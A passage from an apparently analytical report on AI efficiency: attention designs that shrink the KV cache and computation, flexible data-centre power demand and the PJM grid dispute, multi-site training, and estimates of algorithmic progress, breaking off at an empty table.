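DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the smallest cache of any model discussed here. It takes 890 bytes per token, a quarter of V4-Flash's and 1/437 of that of the company's first model. A million tokens fit into 0.89 GB, less than the example model needs for 3,000. The saving has several sources. The model merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into one entry, lets several layers use the same entries, and stores them in 4 bits. (Each layer also keeps a small separate cache of the most recent tokens, which doesn't grow with the text.)

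V4.1-Flash also does less arithmetic when it reads a prompt. In an ordinary transformer, every prompt token must pass through every layer, because each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the one before. In V4.1-Flash, the upper 20 layers compute theirs from the output of layer 20, except for those in the small cache of recent tokens. Most prompt tokens can therefore stop at that layer, halfway through the model. The model uses 8 billion weights per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode, which suits agents that read far more than they write.

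DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash overall. But V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights, not counting its lookup tables, compared with V4-Flash's 284 billion, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a smaller cache made the model worse than it would otherwise have been.

### Sparse attention

In sparse attention, a small extra component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention reads only the ones with the highest scores. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, group tokens into blocks of 128 and read the best 16 blocks, or 2,048 tokens, however long the text is. For a text of N tokens, the arithmetic in one layer is:

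full attention: 2 × query heads × head size × N²

sparse attention: index heads × index size × N² + 4 × query heads × head size × N × tokens read

The indexer still processes every earlier token, so its computation grows with N², but it needs less computation because it has fewer heads. Lai and colleagues' model has 64 query heads of size 128 and 4 index heads. If the index heads also have size 128, the arithmetic for a text of 1,048,576 tokens falls 28.4-fold, which matches their figure. At that length, the indexer accounts for about 89% of the remaining arithmetic, and the reduction can never exceed 32-fold, however long the text.

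Lai and colleagues measured speed-ups of 14.2 times in prefill and 7.6 times in decode on H800 GPUs at a million tokens. Both are well below 28.4 because the chip also has to sort the scores, gather the selected blocks and balance the work among its circuits, and it reads memory less regularly.

Qwen's newest model reduces the indexer's computation by scoring tokens in groups of four. Its sparse attention is faster than full attention only when the context is at least about 64,000 tokens long. At a million tokens, it is 7.6 times as fast in prefill and 4.9 times as fast in decode, but these figures are for the attention step alone, and only a quarter of the model's layers use sparse attention.

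Selecting tokens doesn't shrink the cache, because a later token may need any earlier one. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) points out that prefill machines must still send the whole cache to decode machines. DeepSeek therefore combines selection with compression in V4. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 of V4-Flash's layers select the best 512 entries, and another 20 read a cache in which one entry stands for 128 tokens.

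DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. Its cache is about 2% of what the example model's set-up of eight 16-bit key-value heads of size 128 would need. DeepSeek counts an operation on shorter numbers as less than a full one, so part of the fall in arithmetic comes from quantisation.

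In V4.1-Flash, the arithmetic for each new token rises by only a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. In the example model with full attention, it would rise about 19-fold.

Developers' tests show little loss of quality from sparse attention. Lai and colleagues trained models with 109 billion weights and compared sparse with full attention on texts of 128,000 tokens. With sparse attention, the overall score fell from 46.53 to 45.93 on one set of tasks and rose from 72.00 to 72.12 on another. The largest drop was 2.1 points, on finding relevant passages. On the hardest retrieval test, Qwen's model scored 26.44 at a million tokens with sparse attention and 20.71 with full attention. Both scores are low, so a model that accepts a million tokens can't necessarily use them reliably.

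### Linear attention and state-space models

Full and sparse attention keep an entry for every token or group of tokens. Linear attention replaces these entries with a square table of numbers in each head, called the state. It leaves out the softmax, the step that compares each score with all the others, so the model can combine keys and values in advance. For each token, the model multiplies the key by the value and adds the result to the state, then multiplies the state by the query to get the output. With heads of size 128, the state has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers however long the text is, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens.

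Plain addition gives poor results when a key comes up again. Suppose the model stores the value 5 under a key and later stores 7 under the same key. Looking up the key then returns 12. Gated DeltaNet, the version in Qwen's models, first checks what the state returns for the key and adds only the difference:

error = new value − value the faded state returns for the key

new state = fading factor × old state + write strength × key × error

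With a write strength of 1 and no fading, the error is 2 and the next lookup returns 7. The fading factor, between 0 and 1, lets old content disappear. The model recalculates both settings for each token.

State-space models, such as the Mamba series, also carry a fixed-size state from token to token, but their equations come from control engineering. *Mamba-3* (2026) uses complex numbers to update the state, so the state's contents can rotate as well as fade, which helps the model track repeating patterns. One version also does more arithmetic per update, which makes the model stronger at about the same inference efficiency as Mamba-2 but slows training.

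A state of fixed size cannot recall everything exactly. At most 128 keys of 128 numbers each can be fully independent, so once a head has stored more than 128 values, they begin to interfere. A long text has many thousands of tokens. The model can learn to keep what is likely to matter, but a user may ask about a detail it didn't keep, such as a telephone number on page 40.

### Hybrid models

Most developers therefore mix the two kinds of layer. Kimi Linear, which Moonshot released in October 2025, has one layer of latent attention for every three linear layers. Only a quarter of the layers add to the cache, so the same mix would shrink the example model's cache from 12 GB to about 3 GB, plus the fixed states. The two savings multiply because latent attention stores less in each layer and mixing leaves fewer layers that add to the cache. *Prefill-as-a-Service* calculates the combined saving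 for Ring-2.5-1T, which has seven linear layers for each full one. Latent attention shrinks the cache by a factor of about 4.5 compared with grouped-query attention, and the mix shrinks it by a further factor of about 8, for a total of about 36.

A hybrid's speed advantage grows with the length of the text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* reports about the same speed as full attention at 4,000 tokens, nearly 4 times the speed at 128,000, and 6.3 times at a million. The company has since used the design in its largest model, for which *Kimi K3* lists 69 linear-attention layers and 24 latent-attention layers. If each latent-attention layer stores 576 16-bit numbers per token, as in Kimi Linear, a million tokens need about 28 GB, compared with 328 GB for the example model.

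The Qwen Team tested whether a hybrid is as good as full attention by training three versions of a model with 25 billion weights on the same 480 billion tokens. One used full attention in every layer. The other two replaced it in three of every four layers, one with Gated DeltaNet and the other with sliding-window attention, which reads only the last 128 tokens. Across nine tests, full attention averaged 49.87, the sliding-window hybrid 51.15 and the DeltaNet hybrid 53.81. Most of these tests have short questions, so they don't measure recall over long texts. DeltaNet's advantage may also shrink in larger models. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) compared it with full attention in very small models and found that its lead disappeared as the models became wider.

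Developers disagree about how many linear layers to use for each full one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that three teams independently settled on three, because a ratio of one to one wastes cache and seven to one loses recall. However, Ring-2.5-1T uses seven to one.

Hybrids also have a new memory bottleneck. At every step, the chip has to read and update a separate state for each user in every linear layer. *SketchSSM* (2026) measured three recent hybrids, including Qwen's newest model, and found that these reads and updates took 42 to 75% of decode time when the server handled as many users as it could. Faster kernels can recover some of that time. In training, Qwen's new kernel for DeltaNet runs the forward pass two to three times as fast as the one it replaced, so comparisons made with the old kernel understated how fast the design could run.

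Serving software needs changes too, because it is designed around the KV cache, as *KVBuffer* (2026) notes. Many requests begin with the same text, and a server with an ordinary cache can reuse the entries up to the first token that differs. A linear layer's state mixes everything up to one point, so the server can reuse a state only if it saved that state at a point within the shared text.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

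The best-known evidence against these designs comes from the Chinese company MiniMax. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, mixed linear and full attention, but the later M2 used full attention in all 62 layers. MiniMax (2025) explained in a post that forms of attention that need less computation were not yet clearly better than full attention in a working system.

The company's later report on M2 gives three reasons. First, the hybrid seemed to match full attention on standard tests, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to find one fact before it can look for the next. Second, such losses are hard to detect. MiniMax designed small tests to predict them, but found that good results on these might not carry over to larger models or new tasks. Third, linear attention had software problems. It was often memory-bound even in training, lost accuracy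 when the company stored its state in fewer bits, and lacked support for reusing shared prompts.

MiniMax also tried hybrids with sliding-window attention for M2 and continued training them on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The results before fine-tuning show why short tests can mislead:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
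| Mathematics | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating with reference material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

After fine-tuning, the hybrid solved fewer software problems (50.2 against 54.7) but did better on some shorter tasks. These experiments tested not linear attention but sliding windows, which cut a layer off from everything before the window. MiniMax published no comparable table for its linear hybrid, so outsiders can't tell how large the loss in multi-hop reasoning was.

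Theory partly supports MiniMax's concern. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that, to solve certain multi-hop problems, a hybrid block that reads only a few selected tokens needs memory that grows at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size. A complete model stacks many such blocks, so the proof doesn't show that large hybrids must fail.

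Serving a model with full attention takes a lot of memory. If M2's 8 key-value heads have the usual size of 128, its cache for a text of 192,000 tokens takes about 49 GB at 16 bits. V4.1-Flash would need 0.17 GB for the same text.

tscholak (2025), whose team builds hybrid models, argued in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax's post hadn't said efficient attention had failed, though some readers took it as proof of that. MiniMax's later work supports his reading. By June 2026 the company had released M3, which uses the sparse attention that Lai and colleagues designed. M3 still keeps the keys and values of every token, so MiniMax returned to efficient attention but not to a fixed-size memory. Moonshot built Kimi K3 mostly out of linear layers. The two companies have different answers to the recall problem, and nobody has published a comparison of both designs at full size with the same training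 data.

### The cost of a new design

A new kernel such as FlashAttention speeds up a model that already exists. A new architecture usually needs new weights, so somebody has to train a model. M2's main training run took about

6 × 9.8 billion weights × 29.2 trillion tokens ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

without the arithmetic in attention. At 40% utilisation, that is 1.2 million H100-hours, or 25 days on 2,000 GPUs. At the $1.40 an hour that Patel estimates an H100 costs its owner, the run would cost about $1.7 million. The developer also pays for data, staff, later stages of training and experiments that fail. MiniMax's unsuccessful trials with sliding windows may have used a substantial fraction of the computing time of the main run.

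Converting a trained model takes less computation than training a new one. Lai and colleagues took a model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens with full attention, switched it to sparse attention and trained it on another 400 billion. It performed about as well as a full-attention model on most tests, though a version trained with sparse attention from the start did better on many of them. Qwen's conversion took about 200 billion tokens.

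Even a complete training run costs far less than a fab or a power plant, and MiniMax had a model with sparse attention only about eight months after its post on M2. But a data centre operator who serves another company's model usually has to wait for the developer to release one with a more efficient architecture, though the operator can install faster kernels or quantise the weights in the meantime.

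## Software that eases the power limit: flexible demand and training across sites

Software that changes when and where chips draw power can sometimes help a data centre that is still waiting for a grid connection. Faster kernels, lower-precision numbers and leaner models get more tokens out of a data centre's electricity, but they don't help before it is connected.

The region in the earlier example has a peak demand of 100 GW and no headroom, so it has to turn away a 1 GW data centre that runs at full power all year. It can connect the data centre without a new power plant if the data centre agrees to cut back whenever other customers need more than 99 GW, by enough to keep the total at 100 GW. This arrangement is called flexible demand, and it depends on the data centre having work that can wait.

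### Slowing, pausing and moving jobs

A training run that lasts weeks can pause for a few hours without much harm, and so can a job summarising documents that are due by morning, but a chatbot has to answer its users promptly. Google's *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* says that Search, Maps and cloud customers in healthcare need constant reliability.

Operators have three main ways to reduce the power of the jobs that can wait:

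- **Power caps.** The operator sets a limit in watts, and the GPU lowers its voltage and clock speed to stay below it. This takes effect almost at once. But a cap saves nothing if the chip already draws less, and Nvidia's GPUs draw only 45 to 60% of their rated power in decode, according to Golden and colleagues.
- **Pausing.** The software saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the running averages that guide their adjustment, and stops the job. The job later resumes from the same point. Without a fresh checkpoint, it would lose all the work since the last one.
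- **Fewer chips.** The job saves a checkpoint and continues more slowly on some of its GPUs.

An operator with several data centres can also send work to a region where power is plentiful.

A utility needs to know in advance how far demand will fall, how quickly, and for how long. The load also must not rise above its old level when the paused jobs all restart. Sudden drops are also dangerous. After an incident in July 2026, PJM, the eastern grid operator, proposed rules that November to keep large computing loads connected through brief disturbances.

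### The Phoenix trial

Emerald AI, a startup that sells flexible-demand software, tested it in May 2025 on 256 A100 GPUs in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the local utilities wanted power use to fall over 15 minutes to 25% below its average, stay there for three hours, and rise again over 15 minutes. The software met these terms on two days of high demand. In a replay of a 2020 emergency in California, it also cut power use by 15% and then by another 10%.

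Every job had a label for how much speed it could lose, averaged over three to six hours: nothing, 10%, 25% or 50%. None exceeded its allowance in 33 experiments. In the mix with the most inflexible work, 14 of the 32 servers could lose nothing, 4 could lose 25% and 14 could lose 50%. If power fell only in proportion to speed, the available cut would be

(4 × 0.25 + 14 × 0.50) ÷ 32 = 25%

which is exactly what the utilities asked for. Power caps can do somewhat better, because many jobs lose little speed under a moderate cap. But a data centre full of live chatbot traffic would have almost nothing to offer.

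The trial shows that the controls work on a small scale. At 400 watts each, the GPUs draw about 0.1 MW, a thousandth of the power of a 100 MW site. The team measured the power used by the GPUs rather than by the whole building, chose and labelled the jobs, and profiled each one in advance. A utility planning around a real customer would want to see the same result at the building's meter, with jobs from the customer's own users. Ten of the paper's fifteen authors work for Emerald AI.

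### The Duke study

Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a study from Duke University, estimated how much flexible load the existing US grid could take. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions that serve 95% of the country's peak demand. In each region, the highest summer and winter demand on record became the ceiling for that season. They then added a constant new load to every hour and assumed that it would cut back whenever the total passed the ceiling:

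curtailment rate = energy cut in a year ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)

For each region, they looked for the new load at which this rate, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen limit.

| Curtailment rate | New load | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

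A 0.25% reduction in the new load's annual electricity equals about 22 hours without any power, but it would be spread over 85 hours because most cuts are partial.

Losing a little revenue to open sooner looks well worth it for an AI company. If a gigawatt earns $10 billion a year, the low end of Thomas's estimate, losing 0.25% of that costs $25 million, while opening a year earlier brings in an extra $10 billion, or 400 times as much.

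The cuts have to be deep. Even at 0.25%, the new load has to fall by more than a quarter in 35 of the 85 hours, and by more than half in 12. In an hour when existing demand matches its record, the new load has to switch off completely. Colangelo and colleagues write that cuts of roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for as much as 100 GW. In the Duke study's nearest case, 98 GW, the cuts exceed 25% in 71 of 177 hours. For those deeper cuts, software like Emerald's would also need batteries, generators or another site. Norris and colleagues count on-site generators as flexibility, so the 76 GW is not an estimate of what software can do alone.

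They also left out the transmission network, so they would not detect cases where a region has power to spare but the line to a particular site is full. Nor did they check how fast power plants can change their output, or whether solar power has moved the risk of a shortage away from the hours of highest demand. However, they also didn't count the reserves that planners keep above the record peak, an omission that would lead them to underestimate spare power. Those reserves are shrinking in PJM. Its auction for 2028/29 came up about 6,800 MW short, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*.

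### Google's contracts

Google has gone furthest in turning flexibility into contracts. Terrell (2026), in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, announced in March that the company had agreed to 1 GW of demand response, as utilities call such cuts, with five US utilities. Google will limit or shift some of its machine-learning jobs when the grid is short. Terrell, who runs its advanced energy work, says this helps new data centres connect sooner, but not by how much. Google won't disclose the exact terms, as E&E News' *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* reports, so outsiders can't tell how deep or frequent the cuts may be. (Tyler Norris, the lead author of the Duke study, now works there.)

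Other trials have followed Phoenix. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the field, cites a British trial that National Grid declared a success in March 2026. It also cites the Aurora AI Factory, a site in Manassas, Virginia, and a pilot in which the Californian utility Silicon Valley Power exchanges signals with a data centre that runs Emerald's software.

### The dispute at PJM

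PJM wanted the power to impose terms similar to those Google had accepted voluntarily. In August 2025 it proposed that new data centres of more than 50 MW could connect without buying a share of the region's guaranteed supply, if they agreed to lose power before other customers in a shortage. The scheme would be voluntary at first and compulsory if too few joined.

Nearly everybody objected to PJM's plan. Utility Dive reported that the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, said PJM was exceeding its authority. PJM's independent market monitor doubted that data centres wanting 99.999% uptime, or about five minutes of downtime a year, would accept such cuts. It also warned that interruptions would become much more frequent if PJM added 10 to 30 GW of data centres without matching supply. This second objection is more serious because it also applies to voluntary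 schemes. Each new flexible customer uses some of the hours of spare capacity that earlier ones were counting on. A Kentucky utility said the plan would hold down the price of guaranteed supply and so discourage investors from building power plants.

The data centre companies prevailed that time, but Latitude Media's *Hyperscalers give PJM a counterproposal on load flexibility* reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and three power companies accepted the need for flexibility and offered their own version. PJM tried again in August 2026. Under the new plan, sites of 50 MW or more that hadn't secured their own supply by June 2027 would have their power cut first and receive some compensation. PJM can't disconnect individual sites itself, so it would have relied on utilities and state governments.

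On 9 October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of PJM's plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate against large customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC approved only a registry of large loads. One commissioner, David Rosner, thought data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers in an emergency, but said that states had to write that rule (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). Four days after the ruling, warm weather and maintenance outages left PJM so short of power that a federal emergency order let it call on customers' backup generators as a last resort.

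PJM filed a third plan on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* says the plan would add interim and "non-firm" transmission services, which PJM wants to offer from March 2027. Non-firm customers generally accept that the operator may interrupt their service. Until a regulator approves terms like these, software that lets a data centre in PJM cut its demand may not get it connected any earlier.

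### Exchanging updates less often

A company can also get power at several sites and train one model across them. In the usual method, data parallelism, each site has a copy of the model and processes part of every batch of text. Each site then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each weight should change. The sites must combine their gradients before any of them can start the next batch.

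On a slow connection, this exchange takes far longer than the training itself. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years to train over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second.

DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, makes the exchange rarer:

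1. Every site starts with the same weights and trains alone for many batches, called inner steps.
2. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the start.
3. The sites average these movements and use the result to update the shared weights. This is the outer step, after which they all start again from the new weights.

With 500 inner steps, the sites communicate a 500th as often, and Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss of quality. The loss arises because each site is soon correcting a slightly different copy of the model, and it grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the training computation by 1.5, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates a factor of 6 for 10,000 sites. On the same curve, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times the computation, and therefore much more electricity, to train an equally good model.

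Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, wastes less time because it exchanges one part of the weights at a time while training continues, and sends the numbers in 4 bits. Prime Intellect used an earlier version to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, over the internet. The machines worked for 38 minutes and then spent 7 exchanging data. The model's test results were similar to those of a model trained conventionally with about as much computation. But the largest runs of this kind have used about a thousandth of the computation behind the largest models, and Epoch AI doubts that their organisers will gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

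Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the best, is easier to spread across sites. The machines that write answers can use weights that are a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for every new version. In INTELLECT-2, the machines writing answers did four times as much computation as those updating the weights.

### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Large companies can avoid DiLoCo's loss of quality by laying their own fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* designs a 10 GW training run that uses such fibre. The design has 23 sites, although the subtitle mentions a dozen. The data centres are spread between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia, each near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre connects them.

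The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that increasing the batch size beyond about 1.1 billion tokens helps little. The run therefore needs about 1.8 million updates, and each can take 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days. Epoch AI wants the exchange between sites to add at most 5% to that time, or about a quarter of a second per update.

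With 16 bits per weight, the gradient comes to 1.15 petabits, or 1.15 million gigabits. At 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites, the exchange takes

1.15 ÷ 6 + 0.024 ≈ 0.22 seconds

Light takes 0.024 seconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre. Even if the chips do nothing during the exchange, the run takes at most five extra days.

A network carrying six petabits a second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but would cost little compared with the data centres it connects. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The data centres would cost $90 billion to build and their servers another $150 billion. Spending $410 million on the network is plainly better than using DiLoCo over 23 sites, which might occupy all that equipment for an extra 80 days. Training across sites therefore requires some construction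 as well as software, but the network is much cheaper to build than a 10 GW power supply at one site.

The electricity supply is the weaker part of the design. The 23 plants' spare capacity adds up to almost exactly 10 GW, which leaves no margin, and Epoch AI doubts that these plants would be available. Many stand idle because they are reserved for the grid's busiest hours. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year. When the region needs that plant, the data centre next to it would have to use less power, so the design also depends on flexible demand.

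Spreading the run across sites reduces the effect of such cuts. If a 400 MW site halves its power, the run loses 2% of its capacity, and the software can give that site a smaller part of each batch. But all the sites are in the eastern half of the country, so a heat wave could affect many of them on the same afternoon.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses as long as they can power them. Each long link adds a possible point of failure, fibre across several states needs many permits, and a future training method might require more communication than the links can carry. Epoch predicts that single sites will reach about a gigawatt or more, and that runs beyond 10 GW will use networks of sites. Companies may turn to smaller sites sooner, because utilities take over 55 months to process requests for 200 MW or more. Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby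 buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

### Total energy

A 10 GW training run that lasts 100 days uses up to 24 terawatt-hours, whether it is done at one site or 23. Splitting it across sites may add a little, because chips still draw some power while they wait for data. Pausing a job mostly postpones its electricity use. Power caps can save some energy, since chips often work more efficiently at lower speeds, but the caps apply for only a few hours a year.

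Flexible demand and training across sites change where and when the grid has to deliver energy, and with regulators' consent they can shorten the wait for a connection. Each also makes up for some of the other's gaps. The Duke study of flexible demand did not account for full transmission lines, which a company can avoid by splitting a training run across many small sites. Flexible demand can help during the hours when a whole region is short of power, when splitting a run does not.

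By the five sorting questions, flexible demand resembles other software remedies in its cost, speed and ease of copying, but it has an unusually firm limit because it stops helping once the spare hours are full. SemiAnalysis expects companies to add 21 GW of data centres in 2026 and more every year after that. Even if all 76 GW were usable and no other customer wanted it, the new data centres would use it up in less than four years.

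## How much hardware software has replaced so far

Researchers measure the combined effect of better training software by how much the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time, which they call algorithmic progress. If one model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train and a model released a year later reaches the same score with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the gain is fivefold. A company could then train five such models on the chips that used to train one.

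GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴, less than a fifth as much. Yet the DeepSeek model scores 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, while GPT-4 scores 21.5. Software has replaced some hardware, but estimates of how much differ widely.

These estimates count arithmetic operations (FLOP), so they leave out some savings. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that FlashAttention saves time and energy without reducing the number of FLOP. Quantisation does too, by reducing the time and energy each operation takes.

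### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain over the period at 22,000 times, which is only 2.5 times a year over eleven years. The estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models appeared, so it is best treated as a record of past progress.

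Comparing models over many years is difficult because old tests become too easy for new models, while old models fail the new tests completely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one scale of capability and fitted the following relation:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they needed models that differed in size but not in method, and used three generations of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual gain was

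e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The whole result depends on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The first two Llama generations imply gains by a factor of 5 and 4 a year, but Llama 3.1 implies a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the paper's author took the first model to reach the score and every later model that reached it with less training computation than any before. A line through these models shows how fast the computation needed for that score fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60-fold. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold,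 with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

| Estimate | Models | What it follows | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Accuracy in predicting text | About 3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | Software quality, b | 6 (1–50) |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best software | Software quality, b | 9 (3–40) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Least computation to reach a score | 16–60 |

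MIRI measures how fast followers catch up, and catching up is easier than reaching a level of performance first. A follower already knows that the goal is possible and can train on the answers of the leader's model. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude this effect by leaving out models they knew had learned from larger ones.

MIRI's method is also sensitive to single models. Its rates at different scores range from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. One reason, according to the full post, is that Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less computation, but software didn't improve tenfold in that week. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowers the average from 57 to 44 but leaves the median at 16, so these two models don't explain the high result. A harder problem, which commenters on the post raised, is that developers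 increasingly tune their models to such tests, and test questions leak into training data.

Some of the computation saved in training is also needed later, during inference. The post compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beats Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training computation, but it costs more to run because it writes many more tokens before it answers. A company that serves millions of users might need more chips to run the newer model, even though training it took fewer.

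Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although the researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset. Better data still reduces the hardware needed, but finding or producing it is different work from improving algorithms.

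### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They trained small models with and without each one and found that most reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave a factor of 7.9 because some of them overlap. Including published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens brings the total to a factor of about 76. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

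In one comparison, the gains from a better model design grew with the size of the training run. Before the transformer appeared in 2017, the leading design was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error rate, and 29 times less to reach a lower one, which takes more computation with either design.

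A short calculation shows why. Suppose the error, above a minimum that no model can beat, falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ for the LSTM and C⁻ᵇ for the transformer, where C is computation and b is larger than a. The transformer's saving then grows in proportion to

C^(1 − a ÷ b)

In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, computation grows by a factor of 4.1 each year and the saving grows by 63%, so every tenfold increase in computation multiplies the saving by about 2.2.

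A second gain of this kind came from dividing computation differently between model size and training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to use most of any extra computation for larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models but different results for large ones.

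For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate these gains:

- 352 times from replacing the LSTM with the transformer
- 3.7 times from the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6 times from everything else they considered

They put the total gain at 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first two items, which depend on size, account for 88% of it. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from software would have been perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to ten years of better chips.

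If this is right, software progress depended on hardware growth. A company that had kept its 2012 computers would have gained little from the transformer. Only developers who bought enough chips to train at a scale where the LSTM would have been very inefficient could get the largest efficiency gains. A shortage of power or chips could then slow software progress too, because researchers would neither get the larger gains nor discover which designs produce them.

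The measured rate of improvement also depends on which older design the new one is compared with. As training runs grow, a transformer with mixture of experts improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM. Relative to an ordinary transformer, it reduces the computation needed by a constant factor of about two, so its rate of improvement is zero. A high rate measured against an old design therefore doesn't mean that next year's models will need much less computation than today's.

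The main weakness of this work is how far it extrapolates. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights. Training a model that size on 20 tokens of text per weight takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the 2023 run. Researchers have also spent years tuning transformers, and might have found better settings for large LSTMs with the same effort. The size-dependent gains still made up most of the total when the difference between the two designs' exponents was changed by 25%, but the figure of 352 could easily be far off.

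Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports the general pattern. It puts the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and the training savings from multi-query attention, which shrinks the KV cache, at zero. It places many inventions between these two. Gundlach and colleagues' study ends in 2023, before the switch to reasoning models. According to an Epoch AI estimate that they cite, that switch was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining computation, though it made the models more expensive to run.

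### What prices show

Prices provide evidence about inference. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying its lowest listed price per token by the number of tokens it used. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that gave the best score for their cost, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a mathematics test.

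Only part of this fall is due to software. Chips became cheaper, by about 30% a year for the same performance, which accounts for a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.4. Sellers may also have accepted lower profits. To separate out this effect, *The Price of Progress* looks at models whose weights anyone can download. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none can charge much more than its costs. The prices of these models fell more slowly, and the difference gives a rough measure of shrinking margins elsewhere:

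| | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
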